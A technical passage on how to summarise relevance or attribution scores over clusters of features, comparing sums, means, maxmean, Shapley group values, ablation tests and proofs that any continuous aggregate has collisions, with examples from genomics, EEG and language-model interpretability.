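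Separate totals also depend on how finely we divide the features. If a coarser analysis merged D's 2.6 feature with one of its −2.0 features into a single feature scoring 0.6, the totals would shrink to 3.0 and −2.0, while the sum would stay at 1.0. Separate totals also don't show cancellation inside a single feature, such as x2 in the small network from the first section.

**A positive-only rule** keeps the total at 10 and puts D first with 3.57, or 36% of the output. The rule divides the output of 10 among positive contributions of 14, so every positive score shrinks by the same factor. Simply deleting D's negative scores would leave 5.0. In a deeper network, the rule repeats this division at every layer, and we can't work out the result from the basic scores. The result also hides D's negative scores, since a cluster with only the scores 2.6, 2.2 and 0.2 would get the same 3.57 if the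 output and the other clusters' positive scores stayed the same.

The γ-rule falls between the two. As γ increases, D's value rises from 1.0 towards 3.57, and D overtakes A at γ = 1/3, B at γ = 1 and C at γ = 3. Researchers may not have considered these changes in ranking when they chose γ. Vascotto and colleagues, for example, used the γ-rule because it best kept relevance from vanishing as it passed back through the network. That is a reasonable numerical motive, but the choice also affects how clusters like D rank.

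### The maxmean statistic

Geneticists ran into the same problem with sets of genes. In a typical experiment, they measure the activity of thousands of genes in two groups, such as patients and controls, and give each gene a signed score for the difference. They then want one score for each set of related genes, to find the sets that have changed. Efron and Tibshirani (2007), in *On testing the significance of sets of genes*, proposed a score called maxmean. For a set of n scores $r_i$, it is

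$$S_{\max} = \max(S^+, S^-), \qquad S^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(r_i, 0), \qquad S^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(-r_i, 0).$$

Maxmean averages the positive and negative parts separately and keeps the larger average. For D, the positive part is 5.0/5 = 1.0 and the negative part is 4.0/5 = 0.8, so maxmean is 1.0. Clusters A, B and C have no negative scores, so their maxmean is their ordinary mean. D ranks third by mean and first by maxmean. Unlike the absolute sum, maxmean also lets us report whether the positive or negative part was larger.

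The positive and negative averages both divide by all n members, including those with the opposite sign. Efron and Tibshirani explain why with a set of 99 scores of −0.5 and one score of 10. If each average included only scores of its own sign, the positive average would be 10 and the negative average would be 0.5 in magnitude, so the single score of 10 would determine the result. Dividing by 100 gives 0.1 for the positive part and 0.495 for the negative part, so the 99 weaker scores determine it instead.

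They preferred maxmean to the plain mean because the mean detects only a shift of the whole set in one direction and misses a set whose scores have spread out in both directions. The mean of the absolute values detects spread well but is less sensitive to a shift. Maxmean is a compromise between the two. The mean is $S^+ - S^-$ and the mean of the absolute values is $S^+ + S^-$, so the larger of $S^+$ and $S^-$ is always exactly halfway between the size of the mean and the mean of the absolute values. For D, these are 0.2 and 1.8, so maxmean is 1.0.

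Efron and Tibshirani tested this on simulated data with 50 sets of 20 genes, in which only one set had really changed. The table gives the average p-value for that set in three of their five scenarios. A low p-value means a score that high would rarely occur by chance.

| Change in the set | Mean | Mean of absolute values | Maxmean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 genes up by 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.133 | 0.012 |
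| 5 genes up by 0.6 | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.014 |
| 10 genes up and 10 down by 0.4 | 0.587 | 0.0005 | 0.018 |

Only the last row resembles D. There, the mean misses the change completely, absolute values detect it best, and maxmean detects it well enough. Maxmean was the only score with low p-values in all five scenarios.

This is good evidence for using maxmean to find clusters that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't justify reading maxmean as a share of the output. Multiplying each cluster's maxmean by its size and adding the results gives 14 for our four clusters, because D's negative scores drop out.

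Tibshirani later co-wrote *Bayesian Gene Set Analysis* (Shahbaba et al., 2010), which describes this weakness by comparing two sets of 100 genes. In both, 50 genes score −2. The other 50 score 0 in the first set and 1.5 in the second. Maxmean is 1 for both sets, although twice as many genes have changed in the second. Similarly, D's maxmean stays at 1.0 for any negative total between 0 and −5.0, while its net contribution falls from 5.0 to 0.

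Shahbaba and colleagues propose estimating how widely the effects in a gene set spread around zero, so that changes in both directions count. In a simulation with sets of 20 genes, the estimated spread was 1.11 when all 20 genes had changed, 0.55 when ten had and 0.23 when five had. When only two had changed, it was 0.02, no higher than in sets with no change. They designed the method so that one or two genes couldn't dominate a set. Applied to relevance scores, it could therefore miss a cluster with one strong feature and no other important ones.

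### How large is a large absolute score?

Scores that ignore direction also need a suitable baseline. Efron and Tibshirani built 129 gene sets at random from a breast cancer dataset and scored each by its mean absolute value. A common test, which shuffles the patients' labels and recalculates the scores, flagged 113 of these random sets as unusually high. Scores across the whole dataset were more spread out than in the shuffled versions, so almost any set looked unusually high. Maxmean had the same problem in one of their simulations.

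Their solution is to also compare each set with random gene sets from the same data. We can do this for relevance scores by drawing random clusters of the same size from the same layer. Five features drawn at random from our 55 have an average absolute sum of about 1.6, so D's 9.0 is 5.5 times what we would expect by chance.

For maxmean, Efron and Tibshirani adjust the positive and negative parts separately before taking the larger one. For cluster D, we subtract the average of each part over all 55 features, then divide by its standard deviation. This gives about 1.3 for the positive part and 1.9 for the negative part, so the negative part is now larger. D supports the output slightly more than it opposes it, but its opposition is more unusual because no other cluster opposes the output at all. Researchers who report a direction for each cluster therefore have to say whether they made this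 adjustment.

### Building clusters without opposing features

Another approach is to avoid forming clusters like D. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *ADAG*, which automatically builds supernodes (groups of internal features that researchers treat as one). Their features are individual neurons, which they score with a variant of LRP. They often found neurons that responded to similar inputs but had opposite effects on the output. Grouping features by written descriptions of what activates them could easily put such neurons together.

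ADAG describes each neuron on each prompt with two lists of numbers. One records how much of the neuron's activation came from each input token, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each of the likeliest output tokens. To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. ADAG replaces negative similarities with 0 and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

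$$s = \frac{2ab}{a + b},$$

where $a$ is the input similarity and $b$ is the output similarity. The final similarity is the average of $s$ over all prompts in which both neurons appear in the graph.

The harmonic mean is zero if either similarity is zero, so two neurons need both similar inputs and similar outputs to score above zero. Suppose two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.3. Their ordinary average would be 0.3, which suggests some resemblance, but ADAG gives them a score of 0.

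The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network. ADAG scales each link down according to how strongly its two neurons are linked to all the others, so that well-connected neurons don't dominate. In matrix form, with $S$ as the table of similarities and $T$ as a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity, it calculates

$$L = I - T^{-1/2}\, S\, T^{-1/2}.$$

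The eigenvectors of $L$ with the k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons close together. The standard k-means algorithm then divides the neurons into k groups. The researchers choose k by hand.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They counted the pairs of neurons within a supernode whose contributions had opposite signs for every output token considered:

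| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 supernodes | Opposing pairs, 64 supernodes |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ADAG without scaling the links | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| k-means on the two lists joined together | 14.4% | 10.3% |

The harmonic mean isn't enough by itself, since the method did badly at 64 supernodes without the scaling. The scaling also made the supernodes much more equal in size, but they were still not very distinct. ADAG scored 0.07 with 16 supernodes and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 for how much better each neuron fits its own supernode than the nearest other one.

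The low percentages don't rule out cancellation for a particular output. If two neurons both promote "Texas" but have opposite effects on "Austin", they don't count as an opposing pair, even though they partly cancel when we explain "Austin". For a single output, six of the ten possible pairs in D are opposed. Averaging over prompts can also hide cancellation, because neurons that agree on most prompts can end up in the same supernode and still oppose each other on the prompt we want to explain.

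Even so, the supernodes separated support from opposition well enough for ADAG to label some of them as suppressing an answer, such as "not[southern capitals]". Arora and colleagues then describe each supernode by the plain mean of its members' lists. Averaging is much safer after the grouping than before it, because few members then cancel each other out.

Applied to D, this approach would produce one cluster with a sum of 5.0, which would rank above C, and another with a sum of −4.0. Anyone who wants the net effect of the original concept then has to add the two sums. The approach also doesn't help with brain regions, because their borders come from an atlas rather than the scores.

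### Signed and magnitude versions

The clustering itself can also use or ignore the signs of the scores. Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, links features of tabular data whose scores vary together across many cases, then looks for tightly linked groups. The signed version links features by the correlation between their scores, and the magnitude version uses the cosine similarity of their absolute scores.

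Suppose one feature scores 3, 1, 3 and 1 in four cases, and another scores −3, −1, −3 and −1. Their correlation is −1, so clustering on signed scores treats them as opposites. Their absolute scores are identical, so clustering on absolute scores gives them a similarity of 1 and tends to put them in the same group, where their signed scores would sum to zero in every case.

Moradi uses the magnitude version by default and found that, on most datasets, its groups were more stable than those from raw correlations when the data or settings changed. Stability is useful, but choosing for it here favours the magnitude version, which is more likely to produce groups like D. The two versions also differ in more than how they treat signs, because correlation subtracts each feature's average and cosine similarity doesn't.

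Moradi acknowledges that a group's sum can hide opposing signs and recommends reporting both signed and magnitude views. One of the proposed charts shows the difference by drawing a band from each feature to its group, as wide as the feature's average absolute score, and another from the group to the output, as wide as the average absolute value of the group's sum. For D on a single prediction, bands totalling 9.0 in width would enter the group and a band 1.0 wide would leave it.

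## Does the aggregate match the effect of the whole cluster?

If D's five features affect the output linearly, removing all of them lowers it by 1.0, which matches D's sum. In most networks, however, features interact on the way to the output, so the sum of their individual scores can differ from the score of the cluster as a unit.

### Shapley values for features and for groups

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, shows the difference clearly because it works for single features and for groups. It treats the features as players who join a game one at a time. A feature's value is the change in the output when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining:

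$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

Here $M$ is the number of features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$.

Take the function f = x1·x2·x3, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0 for absent inputs. The output stays at 0 until all three are present, so the last input added is credited with the whole change of 1. Each input is last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and the values for the cluster {x1, x2} sum to 2/3. If we treat the pair as a single input, it is one of two and comes last in half of the orders, so its value is 1/2. Removing the pair from the full input changes the output by 1.

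Redundant features behave differently, as in the function f = min(1, x1 + x2). When both inputs are 1, removing either one doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. If we score each input by removing it alone, the pair's scores sum to 0, which is the problem described earlier for permutation importance. Each input's Shapley value is 1/2, because adding it raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. The two values sum to 1, which matches the effect of removing the pair.

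This match disappears if a feature outside the cluster duplicates the ones inside it. With f = min(1, x1 + x2 + x3), removing the cluster {x1, x2} changes nothing, because x3 alone is enough to keep f at 1.

| Values for the pair {x1, x2} | x1·x2·x3 | min(1, x1 + x2) | min(1, x1 + x2 + x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of single removals | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value as one player | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
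| Effect of removing the pair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of adding the pair alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pair has the same Shapley values in the product and the three-way minimum, although it is indispensable in one and superfluous in the other. With only two players, the Shapley value is the average of the table's last two rows, so it can't distinguish these cases, but reporting the two effects separately can.

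The relevance LRP assigns to the redundant pair depends on how the rule treats a bias. Two hidden units can compute min(1, x1 + x2) as ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which gives 2 − 1 = 1 when both inputs are 1. If the rule's denominator includes the second unit's bias of −1, each input receives 1 from the first unit and −1 from the second, so the cluster's sum is 0 and the bias gets all the relevance. If the denominator leaves out the bias, each input receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the sum is 1.

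Products are harder for LRP because dividing relevance proportionally doesn't give a single rule for them. When one signal gates another by multiplying it, users often assign all the relevance to the gated signal and none to the gate, as Xiong and colleagues describe. The relevance scores in a cluster of gate units can therefore sum to 0 even if changing those units would rescale the whole signal.

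The gap between summed and group values depends on the method. Aumann–Shapley attribution also gives 1/3 to each input of the three-way product. But it gives the pair 2/3 whether we score its members separately or together, because all the inputs move along the same straight line in both cases.

### When summed and group values agree

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, calculate Shapley values with groups as the players. Their $v(S)$ doesn't set absent features to zero. It is the output we would expect, on average, given the values of the features in $S$. They prove that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values under two conditions:

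- The model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group: $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_{G_i})$, where $x_{G_i}$ are the features in group $G_i$.
- The groups are statistically independent, so the features in one group carry no information about those in another.

The model is a sum, so its expected output is the sum of the expected values of the functions $f_i$. The groups are independent, so revealing a feature can change only its own group's term. Each feature therefore gets the same score as if its group's $f_i$ were the whole model, and the scores within a group add up to $f_i$ at the actual input minus its average. Revealing the whole group at once changes that term by the same amount, whichever other groups have already been revealed.

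Interactions within a group don't make the sum of its members' scores differ from the score of the group as a whole. For x1·x2 + x3, the pair {x1, x2} gets 1 either way. In x1·x2·x3, the pair also interacts with x3, which is outside the group. This breaks the additivity condition and produces the gap between the sum, 2/3, and the group's score, 1/2.

Dependence between groups can produce the same gap even in a very simple model. Suppose three columns always hold the same value and the model outputs x1. The value is 0 on average and 1 in this case. Knowing any one column is enough to determine the output, so each gets 1/3. The scores of x1 and x2 sum to 2/3, but the pair gets 1/2 when treated as a single player. Column x3 gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. LRP would give all the relevance to x1.

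Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by type or by statistical dependence. Grouping by dependence makes their independence condition more realistic, because it puts features that carry the same information in the same group. But it doesn't guarantee that the model is additive across groups.

They see no reason to prefer summed values, which take longer to compute and generally aren't proper Shapley values for the groups. With 50 features in 5 groups, the Shapley formula has over 10¹³ times fewer terms for groups than for individual features. However, a group's Shapley value also depends on how the other features are grouped. In a product of four inputs, {x1, x2} gets 1/3 if x3 and x4 are separate players and 1/2 if they form a group. Its summed value is 1/2 in both cases. Sums are therefore easier to compare when researchers are still changing the clusters.

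### Why some error is unavoidable

Could a better attribution method give each feature a score that adds up correctly for every cluster? You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove that this is impossible for some simple functions. They start from a baseline of zeros, insert a set of features $S$, and compare the change in the output with the total score of the groups that lie entirely inside $S$:

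$$\text{error}(S) = \Bigl|\, f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \,\Bigr|.$$

Here $x_S$ is the input with every feature outside $S$ set to zero, and $\alpha_i$ is the score of group $G_i$. For scores of individual features, each group has one member. You et al. add up the errors over all possible sets and prove a lower bound on the total when the function is a sum of two overlapping products.

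The smallest case is x1·x2 + x2·x3, with all inputs at 1 and an output of 2. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, which add up to 2. But the scores for {x1, x3} add up to 1, while the output is 0 when only those two are present. The absolute errors over all sets add up to 4. The lowest possible total is 2, from scores of 0, 1 and 0. Those scores account for only half of the output, so reducing the error over all sets means giving up conservation.

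If we instead give a score of 1 to the group {x1, x2} and 1 to the group {x2, x3}, the error is zero for every set. You and colleagues prove the general version: for a polynomial with m terms, m groups are enough for zero error. (They call features "correlated" when the function multiplies them together, which is different from statistical correlation.)

The groups in this solution overlap because both contain x2. Ordinary feature clusters don't overlap, and in this example every way of dividing the three inputs into separate groups leaves a total error of at least 2, the same as for individual scores. The proof therefore supports scoring groups that match the model's interactions, but not scoring brain regions or other clusters drawn for other reasons.

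You et al. also calculated the lower bound for larger functions and found that it grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. Some of that growth probably comes from the number of sets, which doubles with every added feature.

Their own model, also called Sum-of-Parts, learns up to 20 groups for each input, each containing a fifth of the features. An existing network makes a prediction from each group with everything else masked, and a second learned component weights each prediction. The final output is the weighted sum, so each group's contribution is exact. You et al. report that it performs better than earlier models whose outputs add up in this way. But the exactness applies to the new model, and the original network may have reached its prediction from the complete input differently.

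### Joint relevance across layers

A cluster can also interact with clusters in other layers. Xiong and colleagues' framework covers this case because it treats relevance as a signed measure, like a probability that can be negative. The joint relevance of two clusters in different layers is the total relevance of the walks (routes through the network) that pass through both.

In the small network from the first section, joint relevance separates the two opposing routes behind x2's score of 0. (The table below leaves out the framework's scaling of the total to 1.)

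To test joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues compare it with a quantity they measure by removing neurons. For clusters $P$ and $Q$, this joint contribution is

$$C = f(x) - f_{\setminus P}(x) - f_{\setminus Q}(x) + f_{\setminus P,Q}(x),$$

where $f_{\setminus P}$ is the output without $P$. If the two clusters don't interact, removing both has the same effect as the two separate removals added together, and $C$ is 0. In the small network, the two quantities agree for three of the four walks:

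| Units | Joint relevance | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and h1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 and h1 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 and h2 | 4 | 2 |
| x2 and h2 | −2 | −2 |

They disagree for x1 and h2 because removing x1 would push h2 below zero, where ReLU stops it.

For larger clusters, Xiong and colleagues used VGG16, an image classifier. They took the layers at the end of its first and fifth blocks and ran k-means with k = 8 on the activations at each position in the image. This gave 8 clusters per layer and 64 pairs across the two layers. On a photograph of two goldfish, the pair with the highest joint relevance focused on the upper fish, the third-highest on the lower fish, and the fifth on the upper fish's tail and fins. The second and fourth focused on the background.

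They then correlated the joint contributions with joint relevance and with three simpler scores, using 100 random photographs. They also did this for pairs of single channels, the outputs of individual filters:

| Score for a pair | Channels | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of the two LRP values | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing both | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.00 | 0.16 |

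Joint relevance does much better than the other scores for channels but only slightly better for clusters. Size may be one reason, since a cluster that covers much of the image can have both a large sum and large interactions. Even the best correlation for clusters, 0.40, accounts for about 16% of the variation in joint contributions. The test also favours joint relevance because it measures interaction, which the other scores weren't designed to capture. It doesn't measure how well a cluster's sum predicts the effect of removing that cluster.

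Another definition in the framework could help with supernodes that span layers. It divides each walk's relevance equally among its neurons, so the values of all neurons in the network add up to 1. This is the same as dividing a cluster's plain sum by the number of layers. The cluster of h1 and x1, whose scores add up to 8, would get 8/3, or about 53% of the output of 5. Xiong and colleagues leave a proper study of this version to future work.

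### Removing clusters of EEG filters

Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2022), in *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features*, compared LRP with ablation on the same clusters. They trained a convolutional network to identify sleep stages from 30-second segments of EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The stages were awake, REM and three non-REM stages, from NREM1 (lightest) to NREM3 (deepest).

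Ellis and colleagues grouped the 30 filters in the network's first layer by the frequencies the filters respond to, which gave clusters of 3, 16 and 11. To ablate a cluster, they replaced all its filters with zeros and measured the change in the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

For LRP, they used the positive-only rule and multiplied each cluster's share of the relevance by the proportion of filters outside the cluster, which is 0.90 for the cluster of 3, 0.63 for the cluster of 11 and 0.47 for the cluster of 16. This corrects for size much less than a mean does. It raises the smallest cluster by a factor of 1.9 relative to the largest, while a mean would raise it by a factor of 5.3. If every filter had the same relevance, the cluster of 16 would still rank first and the cluster of 3 last.

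LRP and ablation ranked the clusters in the same order for three of the five stages:

| Stage | Ranked first by both | Ranked second by both |
|---|---|---|
| NREM2 | Cluster of 11 | Cluster of 3 |
| NREM3 | Cluster of 11 | Cluster of 16 |
| REM | Cluster of 11 | Cluster of 16 |

The result for NREM2 is the most informative, because size alone would put the cluster of 3 filters last. It also makes medical sense, since those filters mostly respond to waves in the lower beta band, which includes sleep spindles, the 12 to 14 Hz bursts typical of NREM2.

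The methods gave different results for NREM1 and for the awake stage. One possible reason for the NREM1 difference is that Ellis and colleagues grouped the relevance scores by the stage that the network predicted. On average, only 38% of the segments it labelled NREM1 were NREM1, so the LRP values for that stage mostly describe mistakes. That can't explain the difference for the awake stage, where 95% of the labels were correct.

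Ellis and colleagues also removed one frequency band at a time from each cluster. The effects of these removals didn't add up to the effect of removing the whole cluster, and no single band had much effect on recognising the awake stage. They suggest that the network relies on the shapes of waves as well as their frequencies. Redundancy could produce the same pattern. For example, if the output is min(1, x1 + x2) and both inputs are 1, setting either input to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

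The agreement between LRP and ablation is encouraging, but it comes from one network with three clusters, and two random rankings of three clusters would match one time in six. The comparison also used only one correction for size, so we don't know how well the plain sum or the mean would have agreed with ablation.

### Swapping supernodes in a language model

Removing a supernode can show that a language model depends on it, but researchers also want to know whether its label is right. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test this by swapping one concept for another. For example, they give Gemma-2-2B a prompt whose answer is the capital of Indiana, suppress the features labelled as related to Indiana and amplify those labelled as related to Minnesota. If the labels are right, the model should answer Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis.

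They compared the labelled supernodes with two kinds of control. The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled supernodes, but came from outside every supernode related to the concepts. To build the influence-matched sets, they ignored the labels and added the most influential features in the graph until each set's total influence matched that of the labelled features.

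| Share of swaps that produced the intended answer | Labelled supernodes | Random sets | Influence-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals (2,450 pairs) | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books (90 pairs) | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The labelled supernodes also beat the random sets on founders of companies (41.7% against 7.6%) and painters (18.9% against 1.1%). All these rates count a pair as successful if any of several combinations of supernodes and strengths worked. That raises the rates, but the random sets had the same advantage.

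Human-made supernodes were also available for one prompt, about Dallas. Birardi and Paulo used Texas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. Their supernodes for Texas succeeded for 40 states and the human-made ones for 38. The random sets never succeeded, and the influence-based control succeeded for only 6 states, even with around 100 features per swap.

The influence-matched control matters most for choosing an aggregate. Its sets had about the same total influence as the labelled supernodes but rarely produced the intended answer, so we can't predict from a cluster's total what changing the cluster will do. The total is still a valid measure of the cluster's contribution to the original answer, but the swap tests whether the features can produce a different one.

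Birardi and Paulo also found that in three of the four subject areas, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled supernodes did. By that measure alone, the random sets would have looked more important. These interventions amplify features many times over, so some of the drop may come from disturbing the model in general. A drop in the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a cluster matters unless it is larger than the drop from a comparable random set.

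The tests cover one small model and prompts that require it to combine two facts. Birardi and Paulo didn't compare their supernodes with those from other grouping methods, so the results show that the labels carry useful information but not that their method is the best way to form supernodes.

### Masking genes in order of relevance

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, study networks that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They checked several attribution methods by masking genes in order of relevance. A higher score means that the method's ranking was more faithful to the network, and scores are comparable only within a column:

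| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT (blood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, AttnLRP rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| LRP, AH rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Input times gradient | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Integrated gradients is the straight-line method behind Aumann–Shapley attribution. In its exact form, its scores add up to the change in the output, but it did worse than a random order on scGPT, so a correct total evidently doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

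This partly tests cluster sums, because Cell2Sentence reads gene names as text and can split a name into several tokens. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues add up the tokens' scores to get one score per gene. The LRP results suggest that sums work well for these very small clusters. We would need to repeat the test with means to know whether summing unfairly favours genes with longer names.

They also found a real case that resembles x1·x2·x3. Closely related types of blood cell often share marker genes, which biologists use to recognise them. For four pairs of cell types, each with two shared markers, they calculated how much the markers helped the network choose between the two types, both with and without the markers' interactions with the cell's other genes. The markers' relevance stayed close to zero without the interactions, but with them it varied much more between cells and often favoured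 one of the two types. The two markers therefore get most of their relevance from their interactions with other genes, which no score for the markers alone would show.

### The objection that ablation creates unnatural inputs

Removing a cluster can give the network an input unlike anything it saw in training, so the output may change even if the cluster contained nothing important. In *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* (2023), Ellis, Sendi and colleagues raise this problem for a network that identifies sleep stages from brain activity, eye movements and muscle activity. The usual ablation replaces one of these signals entirely with zeros, which is highly abnormal for such recordings.

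They replaced the signal with imitation electrical noise instead. Lights and power lines often leave a 50 or 60 Hz hum in recordings, and a faulty electrode may pick up nothing else, so a trained network should have learned to ignore it. Replacing signals with noise generally identified the same signals as most important as replacing them with zeros did. Brain activity mattered most for every sleep stage except NREM1, for which eye movements mattered most. Several effects were significantly larger with the noise.

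The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two replacements were similar. Ellis and colleagues had scaled each signal to a standard deviation of 1, and both the hum and the random noise they added to it had a size of only 0.1. The recordings had 100 samples per second, or just two per cycle of a 50 Hz wave. Depending on where in its cycle the wave starts, every sample of the hum could be zero, leaving only the random noise.

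Another reply is to use LRP, which avoids unnatural inputs because it doesn't change the input. LRP and ablation mostly agreed about which signal mattered most when the network classified a segment correctly, but agreed less often when it didn't. When the network mistook NREM1 sleep for wakefulness, LRP gave more relevance to eye movements than to brain activity, but ablation did not. Ellis and colleagues point out that ablation measures how sensitive the network is to losing a signal, while LRP estimates how much the network relied on that signal for a particular classification. LRP therefore can't replace ablation if we want to know what would happen without the cluster.

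Jullum and colleagues instead average over plausible values of the missing features, given the ones that are present. This keeps the inputs realistic if we know how the features depend on each other, but we rarely do, and poor estimates of that dependence can make the scores badly wrong. Averaging this way also changes what the scores measure. If three columns are identical, the remaining column determines the missing values, so removing x1 and x2 has no effect even though the model uses only x1.

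Comparable random sets, like those of Birardi and Paulo, help with any kind of ablation. If the damage came only from giving the network unusual input, a random set of the same size should do about as much damage as the cluster. The choice of control still matters, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found with a simulated gene network. They tested whether LRP scores could identify the genes that each altered gene directly regulates, though they knew the answer only for the six genes that responded most. The scores did better than two common random controls, but they matched the true network no better than they matched rewired versions in which each gene kept its number of links. The scores identified genes that respond strongly but did not show which were direct targets.

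## Can one number represent a heterogeneous cluster?

Suppose a fifth cluster, E, has scores of −1.6, 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.8. It has the same size (5), sum (2.0), mean (0.4) and median (0.4) as cluster A, whose five scores are all 0.4. A reader can't tell the two clusters apart from these four numbers, even though one of E's features opposes the output and another has a score higher than the cluster's sum.

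The maximum does separate them, at 2.8 for E and 0.4 for A, but it can't tell E from five scores of 2.8. We might hope that a cleverer formula would avoid such collisions altogether. This is impossible if the aggregate is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the scores never makes it jump. (The median is continuous in this sense. It moved a long way in the earlier examples only because a score did.)

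### Why every continuous aggregate has collisions

The proof needs only two features. Take the clusters (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). If the aggregate gives any two of them the same value, we have a collision. Otherwise, one of the three values lies between the other two. Suppose it is the value of (1, 1), as it is for the sum, the mean and the maximum.

We can turn (0, 0) into (2, 2) gradually by raising one score from 0 to 2 and then the other. Along the way, a continuous aggregate takes every value between its first and last, including the value of (1, 1). But the cluster is never (1, 1) itself, because at least one of its scores is always 0 or 2. Some other cluster on the route must therefore have the same value as (1, 1). For the sum it is (0, 2), and for the maximum it is (0, 1).

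If (0, 0) has the middle value instead, the same argument works for a route from (1, 1) to (2, 2). If (2, 2) has the middle value, we use a route from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In a larger cluster, we can vary two scores and hold the rest fixed.

Reporting several aggregates helps, but Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020) prove in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* that distinguishing all possible clusters of n real-valued scores requires at least n continuous aggregates. They were studying graph neural networks, where each node combines its neighbours' messages into a fixed number of values.

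Their proof relies on the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. A popular illustration is that, at any moment, some pair of opposite points on the Earth's surface has the same temperature and air pressure. The sorted lists of three scores fill a three-dimensional region, which contains a sphere. Each point on that sphere is a different cluster. If we replace temperature and pressure with two aggregates, some pair of opposite points has the same two values, so two different clusters have the same aggregates. The same argument works for n scores and n − 1 aggregates.

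It is also possible to manage with exactly n. The obvious way is to report the smallest score, the second smallest and so on, which amounts to listing them all. Another way is to report the first n power sums:

$$p_k = \sum_i r_i^k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, n.$$

Two of D's scores are 2.6 and −2.0. Their sum is $p_1$ = 0.6 and the sum of their squares is $p_2$ = 10.76. The product of two numbers is always $(p_1^2 - p_2)/2$, which is −5.2 here. The scores are therefore the solutions of $x^2 - 0.6x - 5.2 = 0$, which are 2.6 and −2.0.

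With more scores, Newton's identities do the same job:

$$k\,e_k = p_1 e_{k-1} - p_2 e_{k-2} + p_3 e_{k-3} - \cdots \pm p_k e_0, \qquad e_0 = 1.$$

The numbers $e_k$ are the coefficients, apart from alternating signs, of the polynomial whose roots are the n scores. Corso and colleagues use the mean and the moments around it, which contain the same information, and add one more aggregate if the cluster size can vary.

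This saves no space, because cluster C would need 40 power sums for its 40 scores. The last sum would be 4 × 10⁻³⁹, so rounding errors would make the method useless in practice.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on continuity. If we round scores to one decimal place, a single number can record every score in a cluster. Suppose each score of 0 adds 1 to the total, each 0.1 adds 100, each 0.2 adds 10,000, and so on. As long as no more than 99 features share a score, the digits of the total, read in pairs from the right, give the number of features with each score. The total is 500,000,000 for A and 4,000 for C. Corso and colleagues prove a more general version for scores that come from a countable set of values.

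Computers store scores with limited precision, so a code like this always exists, but it is no use as a measure of importance. Raising one of C's forty scores from 0.1 to 0.2 would more than triple its code, from 4,000 to 13,900.

We can also get round the theorem by using randomness. *Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proves that one aggregate can be enough if we first disturb the scores at random, provided none of them is zero. For example, we could drop each feature with a probability of 50% and add up the rest. A's total would always be between 0 and 2.0, while E's could range from −1.6 to 3.6. But we would have to repeat this many times to see the difference, so we would report a distribution rather than a single number.

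The more important limit is that the theorem is about recovering every score, which many users don't need to do. If a user wants to know what share of an output of 10 a cluster received, the answer is 20% for A and would be 20% for E. The sum correctly gives both the same value, and knowing the individual scores wouldn't change either answer.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) makes a similar point about the mean, which is the same for A as for a cluster of ten features that each score 0.4. This doesn't matter for a task that depends only on the proportions of different values.

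A single value also loses little when the members are alike. If we replace every score in a cluster with the mean, the average squared error is the square of the standard deviation. This error is zero for A and C, so the size and the mean reproduce every score exactly. If C's scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.11 instead, no score would be more than 0.02 from the mean. A perfect summary of every possible cluster needs n numbers, by the theorem, but many real clusters may need only two or three.

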